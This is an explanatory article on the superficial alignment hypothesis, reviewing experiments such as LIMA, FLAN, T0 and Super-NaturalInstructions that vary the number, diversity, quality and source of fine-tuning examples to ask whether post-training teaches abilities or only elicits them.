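# Testing the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis by Varying the Size, Quality and Source of Tuning Data

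## What the hypothesis says and how tuning data can test it

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in the first and longest stage of training, by learning to predict text, and that the later stages, which turn it into an assistant, mainly set the style and format of its answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", which is also the name of the model they trained. Much of the debate since then has relied on experiments in which researchers change the amount, quality or source of the data for the later stages and see what the model can then do.

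### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, it goes through a huge collection of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), had gone through 3,896 billion tokens by the end of its first stage, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). Many developers then add mid-training, a late part of pre-training on selected data. In *ReMiT* (2026), for instance, each model trains on 50 billion tokens of general web text mixed with code, mathematics and scientific reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may well follow a question with more questions.

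Post-training covers everything after that. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts, pairs each with a response, and trains the model to reproduce the responses. In one of LIMA's examples the prompt comes from someone who is starting a book club with friends and wants an email invitation. The response announces an example email, gives a subject line, and follows with a short, friendly message that has bracketed gaps for the friend's name, the date and the sender. For a prompt *x* and a response of tokens *y*₁ … *y*ₙ, training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

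−Σ log p_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

which is to say that it makes each token of the response more probable, given the prompt and the response so far. The sum commonly leaves out the prompt's own tokens, as in the set-up of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), so the model practises answering requests and not writing them. Other kinds of post-training replace the model response with a different signal: a mark for the better of two responses, or a reward for a correct answer.

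The intuition behind the hypothesis is that a model can learn from the book-club email to answer a request for an email by writing one, in a certain tone and with blanks for missing facts, but can hardly learn English or what a book club is from it.

### One definition, three claims

Zhou and colleagues define the hypothesis as the claim that what a model knows and can do comes "almost entirely" from pre-training, and that alignment shows it which of the many formats it has already met to use with people. Their words for what pre-training supplies are "knowledge" and "capabilities". Pre-training text contains many kinds of writing, such as forum arguments, encyclopaedia entries and exam answers, and on this view tuning picks out the kind that suits an assistant. "Alignment" here means only fitting a model to its users' requests. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising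 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, prefer to say that a model is "adapted", to avoid confusion with the wider sense of "alignment" in AI safety.

From the definition Zhou and colleagues draw a corollary: if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. They tried 1,000, about 750,000 tokens in all, and got an assistant that human judges often rated level with far more heavily tuned ones. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, later split the whole into three claims:

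- the knowledge claim: a model's knowledge comes from pre-training;
- the style claim: post-training teaches style and no new abilities;
- the few-examples claim: a small number of examples saturates performance on a task, meaning that more data no longer raises the score.

Some of the hypothesis's claims could be true and others false. If a model needed 50,000 examples to learn a style, the claim that a few examples are enough would be false, but the claim about style could still be true. A model might also learn new facts in tuning without getting any better at reasoning.

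The split also makes the original claim stronger. It changes "almost entirely" to "entirely", and it replaces a set large enough to "sufficiently tune" a model with one that exhausts what tuning can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to this reading. They point out that the 2023 definition leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" unexplained, and that gaining the last few points on a task may take any amount of further information. A statement of the hypothesis therefore has to name a target level of performance. Their version measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to that level. The objection is fair, but they decline to fix any one level as the test, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

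*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls the hypothesis "a dominant perspective" on what fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) presents a narrower version, in which a small amount of supervised fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. This version keeps the claim that a few examples are enough to teach format, but drops the claim that post-training as a whole teaches only style.

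### Why it matters for safety

Developers instil much of an assistant's behaviour after pre-training, including declining some requests, admitting ignorance and following instructions. If the hypothesis is right, these habits form a thin layer over a base model whose abilities, including dangerous ones, are unchanged. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why this matters for misuse. People with modest resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with little data and computing power, but the barrier is higher and more predictable if they have to teach the model that ability.

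Even if a model learns a habit from a few examples, removing the habit may take more, so removal has to be tested in a separate experiment.

### The forerunner

Zhou and colleagues support their corollary by citing *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), a study from before chatbots were widely used. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of the text model T5, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 examples of each of twelve tasks. With repeats and different settings, they trained 7,680 models in total.

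The effect of adding examples depended on the form of the task. On open questions, where the model sees only the question, more examples barely changed the score. Going from 32 to 2,048 examples moved the score on the trivia set TriviaQA by less than two points, while each of the two larger steps up in model size roughly doubled it. More examples helped a great deal on tasks that supply a passage or a list of candidate answers. The cleanest comparison comes from one set of questions recast in three forms. The table gives the 800-million-parameter model's scores, out of 100, for word overlap with the right answer.

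| Form of the same questions | 32 examples | 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Question with candidate answers | 55.2 | 70.3 |
| Question with a passage containing the answer | 64.6 | 79.4 |

Kirstain and colleagues suggest that a model can learn answering strategies, such as elimination, from a small tuning set, but not new facts. A model asked to choose the capital of Micronesia from four options can rule out Rome and Tokyo and guess between the other two, but to answer without options it must have already seen the name Palikir.

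These results give the hypothesis mixed support. The open questions fit the knowledge claim well. The other two rows fit the few-examples claim less well, since 32 examples left about 15 points still to gain. Early saturation indicates a ready-made ability only if the score is also high, and the top row is nearly flat from the start at about a tenth of full marks.

### From data curves to training stages

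Most of the experiments rest on the same reasoning. Researchers tune one base model on sets of increasing size and plot its score against the number of examples. If the score nears its ceiling after a hundred examples, the tuning probably brought out a skill the model already had, because a hundred examples look like far too few to build a skill such as algebra from nothing. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. The conclusion is a stage attribution, meaning a claim about which training stage an ability came from. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a strong version of the argument. It says that if 1,000 examples lift a model to the reasoning scores of OpenAI's o1-preview, the most natural explanation is that the ability was in the pre-trained weights, and that no post-training can bring out what pre-training never supplied.

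This reasoning reverses the 2023 corollary. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will be enough, but a few examples could also be enough for some other reason. Still, the inference has experimental support. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. Donoway and colleagues mention a direct intervention in which teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. A curve that rises early is therefore evidence of a latent ability, though not proof. A slow rise is even weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

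#### A few examples can teach something new

In a toy model from Donoway and colleagues, a learner considers *m* equally likely rules and sees a single example that only one of them fits. Its uncertainty about the rule falls by log₂ *m* bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 rules, even if the example's label is just yes or no. Donoway and colleagues use this to illustrate elicitation, with the rules standing for skills the model already has. But the arithmetic is the same for a rule the learner can represent and has never applied, and most people would call acquiring that rule learning something new.

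Facts are the clearest example of something a model can learn from tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned a Llama 3 model on 100 news events that happened after its pre-training data ended. The model could then answer most direct questions about these events, using knowledge that was not in its weights before tuning.

Counting examples also understates how much they contain. LIMA's 200 responses from the how-to site wikiHow average 1,811 tokens, and training passed over the whole dataset up to 15 times. The source of the responses also matters. Li and Liu (2026) stress in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the fine-tuning objective raises the probability of whatever responses it receives, whether they come from a person, a search procedure or a stronger model. A thousand solutions from a stronger model may contain steps that the base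 model would rarely or never produce by itself.

#### Needing many examples does not prove the ability was absent

Performance can improve gradually over many tuning examples simply because a task covers many concepts. Suppose a task draws on 100 separate concepts and the model needs to see each at least once. If each example shows one concept at random, the expected number of examples needed to cover all 100 is 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519. Donoway and colleagues use this calculation to illustrate teaching, but it applies just as well to a model that already has all 100 skills and needs one example to elicit each.

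A base model can also have an ability that it rarely shows. Li and Liu describe tuning that stays close to the base model as a reweighting of its responses. The new probability of a response is proportional to p₀ · exp(*R*/β), where p₀ is its probability under the base model, *R* is the reward it earns and β is the strength of the pull back towards the base model. For a correct answer to become more likely than a wrong one, its advantage in *R*/β has to exceed the logarithm of the odds against it. If the base model gives the right answer once in a hundred tries and the same wrong answer otherwise, that threshold is ln 99, or about 4.6. A weak or noisy signal may take a long time to reach the threshold, but a strong one can raise the score from 1% to nearly 100% without adding any new ability.

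This suggests a check that needs no tuning, which is to sample the base model many times and see whether correct answers appear. Li and Liu call the behaviours a model can produce in practice its accessible support, and use "creation" only for training that enlarges it. But whether training counts as creation then depends on the sampling budget, because an answer missing from 100 samples may appear in 10,000.

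Researchers also test the hypothesis by limiting how many parameters tuning can change, or by changing only the prompt and leaving the weights fixed. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully tuned one. This is hard to explain unless the pre-trained model already had much of the ability.

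### What to vary and what to hold fixed

An experimenter who works through the data has six main things to vary, and each tends to drag something else along with it.

| Variable | Question it addresses | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | How soon does the score stop rising? | Training steps, range of topics |
| Number of tasks | Does practice carry over to held-out tasks? | Total examples, variety of wording |
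| Prompt diversity | Does range count for more than volume? | Origin and style of the responses |
| Response quality | Do a few good examples beat many poor ones? | Length, tone, topics that survive the filter |
| Source of responses | Do abilities pass from the writer to the model? | Length, vocabulary, accuracy |
| Starting model | Do the same data work on any model? | Size, design, pre-training data |

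Zhou and colleagues faced the problem in the third row when they tested diversity. They compared 2,000 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, and they acknowledge that the two sites may differ in other ways.

The amount of training is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because no design can equalise both updates and passes over the data while the amount of data changes. Raghavendra and colleagues made three passes over every data set, so at a given batch size 10,000 examples bring a hundred times as many updates as 100 do, and a rising curve combines the effects of more data and more training. Kirstain and colleagues instead fixed the number of updates, at 512 or 2,048, for every set size. Their smallest sets had 24 training examples after some were set aside for validation, so 512 updates of 32 examples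 used each one roughly 680 times, compared with 11 times for the largest sets. To guard against overfitting, they kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation examples.

Researchers face a similar choice with hyperparameters, the settings of the training run such as the learning rate. Using the same settings throughout keeps the comparison clean, but they may happen to suit one data set better than the others. Kirstain and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings for each case, which is fairer but requires eight times as many training runs.

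The test has to stay the same as the tuning data changes, and it should separate format from ability. One training response in the study by Raghavendra and colleagues works out how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. It answers two sub-questions in turn, getting 24 and then 72, and puts the final answer after a row of four hash marks. A grader that looks only for the hash marks will fail a base model that does the sum correctly but leaves them out. A hundred tuning examples would then seem to teach arithmetic when they had only taught the model to add the hash marks. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer.

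The starting model needs the most care, because an ability "already in the base model" may come from general text or, if the model has been through mid-training, from selected mathematics and worked solutions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by starting most of their experiments from the last checkpoint before mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) isolates the effect of mid-training by comparing two reinforcement-learning runs that differ only in their starting checkpoint, with the same prompts in the same order and the same random seed. The run from the mid-trained checkpoint broke the required output format in 0.03% of its attempts, compared with 0.34% for the other run. So in these runs, how reliably the model followed the format, which the hypothesis attributes to tuning, depended on its earlier training.

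## Adding more tasks and more prompt wordings

Between 2021 and early 2023, before the hypothesis had a name, several teams varied tuning data on a large scale. They wanted a language model to carry out a task from a description alone, so they took existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, rewrote each example as an instruction with an answer, and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. This is called instruction tuning, and it is a kind of supervised fine-tuning. They then scored the model on held-out tasks, which were not in the tuning data. A gain on a held-out task cannot come from practice on that task during tuning, so it is better evidence of where an ability came from than a gain on a task the model was tuned on.

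### Three ways to spend 10,000 examples

Suppose a team can collect up to 10,000 examples. It can include more examples of one task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. It can add tasks, such as summarising the reviews. Or it can add prompt wordings, asking "Is this review positive?" in one example and "Would the writer recommend the film?" in another.

| Plan | Tasks | Examples per task | Wordings per task | Examples per wording |
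|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Few tasks, reworded | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Many tasks | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

With ten tasks, a model can often infer the task from the input alone. If every French sentence in the data needs translating and every film review needs a label, the model can fit the data without using the instructions. With 1,000 tasks, many share the same kind of input. The model may have to label one review and write a title for another, and it can only tell which to do from the instruction. Rewording the instructions does less to make the model use them, because all ten wordings of an instruction call for the same answer.

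### The scaling curves

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by task type and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Their model, FLAN, started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. To test the model on one cluster, they tuned a separate copy on the others. When they tested natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they also dropped paraphrase detection from the tuning data because the two tasks are so similar.

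Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did much the same with an 11-billion-parameter T5 to produce T0. They collected prompts from 36 contributors and encouraged variety. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, assembled 1,616 tasks with written definitions. They tuned a T5 model, Tk-Instruct, on up to 757 of them and tested it on 119 English tasks from categories excluded from tuning. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 1,836 tasks. The held-out test for their curve was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

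| Model | What the researchers varied | Range | Effect on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Task clusters | 1 to 7 | Average still rising at 7 |
| FLAN | Datasets per cluster | 1 to 4 | Almost 10% better |
| FLAN | Wordings per dataset | 1 to 10 | Negligible |
| T0 | Prompts per dataset | 1 to 5.7 (average) | Median up on 8 of 11 datasets |
| T0 | Datasets | 39 to 55 | Median up on all 5 datasets |
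| Tk-Instruct, 3 billion parameters | Tasks | 128 to 757 | 48.4 to 54.3 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3 billion parameters | Examples per task | 64 and more | No further gain |
| Flan-T5 | Tasks | 8 to 1,836 | Rising to the end, except in the smallest model |

Adding tasks helped in all four studies, but adding examples per task soon stopped helping in the one study that tested this separately. Wang and colleagues always trained for two passes over their data, so adding tasks also increased the number of updates. Adding examples per task increased it too, yet made no difference beyond 64 examples, so the extra updates alone cannot explain the gains from adding tasks.

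Wang and colleagues saw no benefit beyond 64 examples per task, so 9,360 of the 10,000 examples in the "few tasks" plan look wasted. The same budget would cover 156 tasks at 64 examples each. Between 128 and 757 tasks, their model gained about 2.3 points each time the number of tasks doubled. If that rate also held for smaller numbers, going from 10 tasks to 156 would add about 9 points. Their curves don't show whether 1,000 tasks with ten examples each would do better still, because they varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately.

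#### Do the curves flatten?

Wang et al. and Longpre et al. both describe performance on held-out tasks as growing log-linearly, so each doubling of the number of tasks adds about the same amount. On a linear axis, such a curve appears to level off. Going from 8 tasks to 1,836 takes 7.8 doublings, 5.2 of which come before the 300th task, so a perfectly log-linear curve would show two-thirds of its gain in the first sixth of the tasks.

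Chung and colleagues (2022) made Flan-PaLM by tuning Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the collection that Longpre and colleagues later analysed. Most of its improvement came from the first few hundred of about 1,800 tasks. Steady log-linear growth would produce the same pattern, so it does not by itself show saturation, although readers often take it as evidence of that. Saturation would mean that the gain shrank with each doubling of the number of tasks.

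The result is mixed for the few-examples claim. Each task needs few examples, as the claim predicts, but the score was still rising at 757 tasks, which comes to 48,448 examples at 64 per task.

#### New tasks from old text

Many of these collections create new tasks from existing text by inverting examples, so that the model receives the answer and has to write the question. When Longpre and colleagues removed the inverted examples from the tuning mixture for a 3-billion-parameter T5, its MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while its average on eight tasks from the tuning data stayed at 73.8. The inverted examples draw on the same source datasets as the others, so missing facts probably don't explain the drop. It seems more likely that the model had less practice at reading what the prompt asks for.

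Inverted tasks also make T0's result on prompt wordings harder to interpret. The full T0 model, with an average of 8.03 prompts per dataset, had a higher median score than the 5.7-prompt version on 9 of 11 datasets. But the additional prompts changed the task, for example by asking for a question to fit an answer. Only the increase from one prompt to 5.7 tests the effect of wording. That increase narrowed the spread of scores between differently worded test prompts on 7 of the 11 datasets, so the model became less sensitive to phrasing.

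T0's comparison of datasets is harder to interpret because the researchers did not add datasets at random. They went from 39 to 49 by adding the ones OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, and then to 55 by adding most of SuperGLUE, a well-known benchmark. Some of the gain may come from which datasets they added rather than how many.

#### Why wordings helped T0 and not FLAN

Sanh and colleagues suggest that their prompts were more varied than those of Wei and colleagues, who wrote their own templates, mostly as one-sentence instructions. In one of Sanh and colleagues' prompts, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two questions are duplicates and can be merged. Wei and colleagues found that the small benefit of extra templates disappeared once each cluster had four datasets. This may be because varied tasks and varied wording both stop the model from relying on one fixed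 prompt.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied the extreme case of a single task with a single prompt. They tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested the models with instructions in which 1 meant up, 2 meant down and so on. Success on this test rose briefly during training and then fell almost to zero. When the researchers kept the new instructions but graded the answers by the old commands, success came close to its level on the original task. The models could still solve the puzzle, but they had stopped using the instructions, which had stayed the same throughout training.

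The remedy was to replace the four commands in every training example with random words and to state in the prompt what each word meant. Unlike rewording the prompt, this makes the correct output depend on the instruction. Success on unseen command sets rose markedly, with little change on the original task. When models were instead tuned on a prompt that never changed, they mostly used the commands they were told to use at first, but did so less and less as training continued. A poor score after narrow tuning may therefore mean that the tuning removed an ability, so it is weak evidence that pre-training never supplied it.

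### Controlled experiments on instruction diversity

Nobody can fully measure how real tasks overlap, so Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) invented their own in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. Each instruction is a rule for replacing the first occurrence of one string of letters with another. For example, applying the rule "an → or" to "banana" gives "borana". They kept the training set at one million examples and varied only the number of different rules.

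Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply an unseen rule, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules. Training on more rules also helped when a few rules took up most of the examples. This imbalance made models trained on 1,000 rules perform much worse, but those trained on 10,000 or 100,000 only slightly worse.

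These small models were trained from scratch, so they had no latent ability to bring out. They still went from complete failure to applying rules they had never seen, once the training rules were diverse enough. Generalisation to held-out tasks therefore does not by itself show that tuning elicited an existing ability, because training with enough variety can also teach a general procedure from nothing. The FLAN and T0 results are compatible with either explanation, and other evidence is needed to distinguish them.

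Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a large number of rules is enough by itself. They trained models on rules from a narrow family, such as those whose strings repeat each letter several times, as in "aaabbbccc". The models handled new rules from the same family but scored zero on less restricted ones. Mixing two families, repeated letters and repeated patterns, did not help, but adding a third family built from mirrored strings did. Even with all three families, 500 rules were too few.

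The researchers needed a harder task for a pre-trained model, because large language models already know simple replacement. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 40,000 examples in which it had to replace a word and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. In 40% of the examples, the word to be replaced was absent and the correct response was to copy the sentence. With few distinct instructions, the model got only these copying cases right. It had not learned to replace and encrypt at all, though an overall accuracy of 40% could be mistaken for a partly learned skill. More varied instructions raised the score, and with 9,000 instructions, halving the data evenly across them did not lower it.

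In *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), the same team studied algebra. The base model Mistral 7B received a rule such as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) and had to apply it inside a longer expression. With the total fixed at 50,000 examples, training on more distinct rules gave better results on unseen rules. When the aim was to specialise the model in certain rules, also with a fixed total, accuracy on more deeply nested expressions was highest with some unrelated rules in the mixture and fell when there were too many.

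Later work on practical systems reached similar conclusions. *DIVE* (2026) compares more data with more diverse data for agents that call software tools. Extra data of the same kind mainly improved routines the agents had already practised, and at larger scale it sometimes widened the gap on unfamiliar tools. More diverse data consistently improved performance on those tools. Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned agent's average score by 4.6 points with training data from one domain, and by more as diversity grew. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that a tuning set's coverage of topics and depth of information predict a model's loss well, while a larger set does not guarantee better performance. Zhou and colleagues also compared diverse and uniform prompts, as discussed under LIMA below.

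### A general habit or familiar tasks?

Tuning on many tasks might teach the model a general habit of doing what the prompt says, using abilities the base model already has. This explanation fits the hypothesis better than the alternative, which is that each added task raises the chance that some training task resembles the test. In that case, tuning could be teaching real skills that carry over to similar tasks.

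FLAN's translation scores favour the first reading. The scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. On French-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT scored 7.2 without examples in its prompt and 34.7 with five. FLAN, a version of LaMDA-PT tuned on tasks other than translation, scored 35.5 without examples. The base model could already translate, and tuning on other tasks brought out that ability about as well as five examples did.

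The tasks that did not improve also fit the hypothesis. Some tests only ask a model to finish a sentence, which it practised in pre-training, so instructions add little. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tests of common sense and pronoun reference. If tuning had improved common sense itself, we would expect more gains here. The form of a prompt can also hide much of a model's ability. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the test prompts for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%.

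Removing the instructions from the tuning data is a more direct test. Wei and colleagues trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, then tested it with ordinary instructions. It averaged 37.3 over four held-out task clusters, compared with 55.2 for the full model, so training on the tasks alone was not enough to match the full model. A version trained with the task and dataset names before each input scored 46.6, which recovered about half of the difference.

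But the habit is narrower than "following instructions" suggests, because these models learned to use the kinds of instruction they had seen in training. Wang and colleagues ran T0 on their own held-out tasks, and it scored 32.3. An untuned T5 of the same size scored 30.2, and copying the answer from an example in the prompt scored 28.5. Tk-Instruct, also with 11 billion parameters, scored 62.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long task definitions were too unlike T0's prompts. Their 3-billion-parameter model supports this explanation. Given only definitions at test time, it scored 45.0 after training on definitions, but 22.4 after training on prompts with two worked examples and no definition. Training on both forms made it robust to either.

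The choice of collection can also matter more than the number of tasks. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several earlier collections. Tuning on FLAN's 62 tasks gave an MMLU score of 41.4, while tuning on the more than 1,500 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions gave 35.6. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and FLAN's templates for classification tasks list the possible answers, so the similar format may explain part of the difference. Teams also count tasks differently, as Longpre and colleagues warn, so any curve plotted against the number of tasks is approximate.

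Some of the gains do not look like a matter of format. On the first round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference test where guessing scores 33.3, LaMDA-PT scored 39.6 without examples and 39.0 with five. FLAN scored 47.7 without having been trained on any inference task. Perhaps LaMDA-PT already had the skill and five examples were a poor way to elicit it, or perhaps FLAN's training on reading comprehension and other tasks improved the skill itself.

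A better test would use test tasks at several distances from the training tasks. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark with three levels: new examples of a training task, new tasks from a training category, and tasks from categories absent from training. The researchers also checked about 14,000 pairs of tasks by hand for overlapping text. Their tuned models generalised at all three levels, so similarity between tasks in the same category cannot explain the whole effect.

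None of these designs controls for the contents of the pre-training data, so a task that is new at the tuning stage may already have been common in pre-training. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by answers, which are in effect training data for question answering. They expect such material to explain much of what large models can do without tuning.

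### What changes with model size

Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made the two largest models better at held-out tasks and the three smallest worse.

Wei and colleagues propose that the small models got worse because learning about 40 tasks used up their capacity, leaving less for new tasks. Having less to elicit would explain why the small models didn't gain from tuning, but not why they got worse. If their explanation is right, tuning stored a good deal of task-specific content, which fits badly with the claim that it only selects a style. Longpre and colleagues saw something similar on tasks that were in the tuning data, where scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. The decline came later and was less steep in larger models. It could also have a simpler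 explanation, since each task's share of the training shrinks as the mixture grows.

Eight billion parameters is not a general threshold, however. Sanh and colleagues found gains on held-out tasks with a 3-billion-parameter T5. They suggest two possible reasons: their prompts were more varied, and T5 was pre-trained differently, learning to fill in missing spans of text before learning to continue text. In Longpre and colleagues' runs, only the smallest T5 stopped improving on MMLU before all the tasks had been added. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) likewise describes the benefit of more tasks as unstable in very small models, such as the 80-million-parameter Flan-T5.

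Above that level, more tasks can partly make up for a smaller model. Wang and colleagues got a word-overlap score of 48.0 from T5-large, which has about 800 million parameters, with 757 tasks, and 48.4 from the 3-billion-parameter model with 128. If a model's size reflects how much it absorbed in pre-training, this result is some evidence against the idea that tuning adds nothing of substance. It is not decisive, because the smaller model may just need more tuning to use its abilities reliably, and word-overlap scores reward correct formatting as well as correct answers.

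Parameter count is a rough guide to a base model's capability. Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT, a model from Meta, on a mixture similar in size to Flan's. Longpre and colleagues report that the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.1 on MMLU without examples in the prompt, while the Flan-tuned T5 with 3 billion scored 50.3. T5's original pre-training covered about a trillion tokens, while OPT's pre-training data contained 180 billion unique tokens. The two models also differ in design and in the make-up of their tuning data, so the comparison does not show which of these differences allowed the much smaller model to match the larger one.

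## LIMA: a thousand curated examples

While other teams were adding hundreds of tuning tasks, Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure how much of an assistant's quality comes from pre-training. They tuned their model on only 1,000 examples, which they carefully chose or wrote, and used no reinforcement learning. The resulting model, LIMA, is their main evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

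### The examples

Of the 1,000 examples, 750 come from websites where people ask for help or share stories. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the remaining 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, the task collection described above.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
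| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit story prompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to cooking. Zhou and colleagues dropped five niche sites and sampled the rest so that the biggest didn't dominate. On each site they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own, and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They then discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. They picked the story premises and responses from Reddit by hand because its most popular replies are often jokes.

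For their own examples, the researchers wrote answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. In early trials, this consistent format seemed to improve the model. The researchers also included 13 prompts that the assistant should fully or partly refuse.

Based on the table's figures, the researchers' hand-written examples make up only about a tenth of the roughly 750,000 tokens, while the wikiHow articles supply nearly half.

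### Training and judging

LIMA starts from the largest LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters. Meta pre-trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*), nearly two million for every token in the tuning set. Zhou and colleagues then trained it for 15 passes over the 1,000 examples, with 32 examples per update, or about 470 updates in total.

The researchers could not decide when to stop training LIMA by the usual method of measuring how well it predicted held-out text. As training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, while ChatGPT graded its responses more highly. So the researchers used 50 development prompts to choose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data. LIMA therefore had some human guidance beyond its 1,000 examples.

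For the main test, they used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 of their own. LIMA and five other models each gave one response to every prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and chose the better one or marked neither as significantly better. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs under the same instructions. On a shared sample of 50 pairs, crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, counting half a point when only one of the two judges called a tie.

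The researchers split into two groups, one writing the training and development prompts and the other writing the test prompts. They admit that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand and that its effect is visible in the prompts. The test may therefore suit LIMA better than prompts written by outsiders would.

### Results against other assistants

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which LIMA won, tied or lost.

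| Rival | Crowd workers: win / tie / loss | GPT-4 as judge: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Bard (Google) | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |

The comparison used model versions from April 2023. Zhou and colleagues found LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 striking because DaVinci003 had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's preferences between responses. They conclude that the results strongly support the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

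Most of the comparisons can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the base model. GPT-4 may have beaten LIMA because it had a stronger base model, better tuning or both, and the same uncertainty applies to LIMA's win over DaVinci003. Only Alpaca 65B shares LIMA's base model. Zhou and colleagues made Alpaca 65B by tuning LLaMA on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, whose responses DaVinci003 had generated. This comparison shows that 1,000 examples of one kind can beat 52,000 of another, but not that 1,000 examples are as good as 52,000 of the same kind.

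The table does not include the untuned base model. Touvron and colleagues say that LLaMA 65B could already follow basic instructions without tuning, so the 1,000 examples may have contributed little to some of LIMA's wins. That would support the hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't measure it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* later replaced tuning with a few fixed examples in a base model's prompt, leaving its weights unchanged.

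Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses by hand. They rated 25 excellent, passed 19 and failed six. For 43 of these prompts, the training set contained something similar in format, such as another request for advice. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, they added 13 more prompts to the seven that had no such match. Of these 20 responses, nine were excellent, seven passed and four failed. In response to one of the unfamiliar prompts, LIMA wrote a stand-up routine about an electricity company in the style of the comedian George Carlin.

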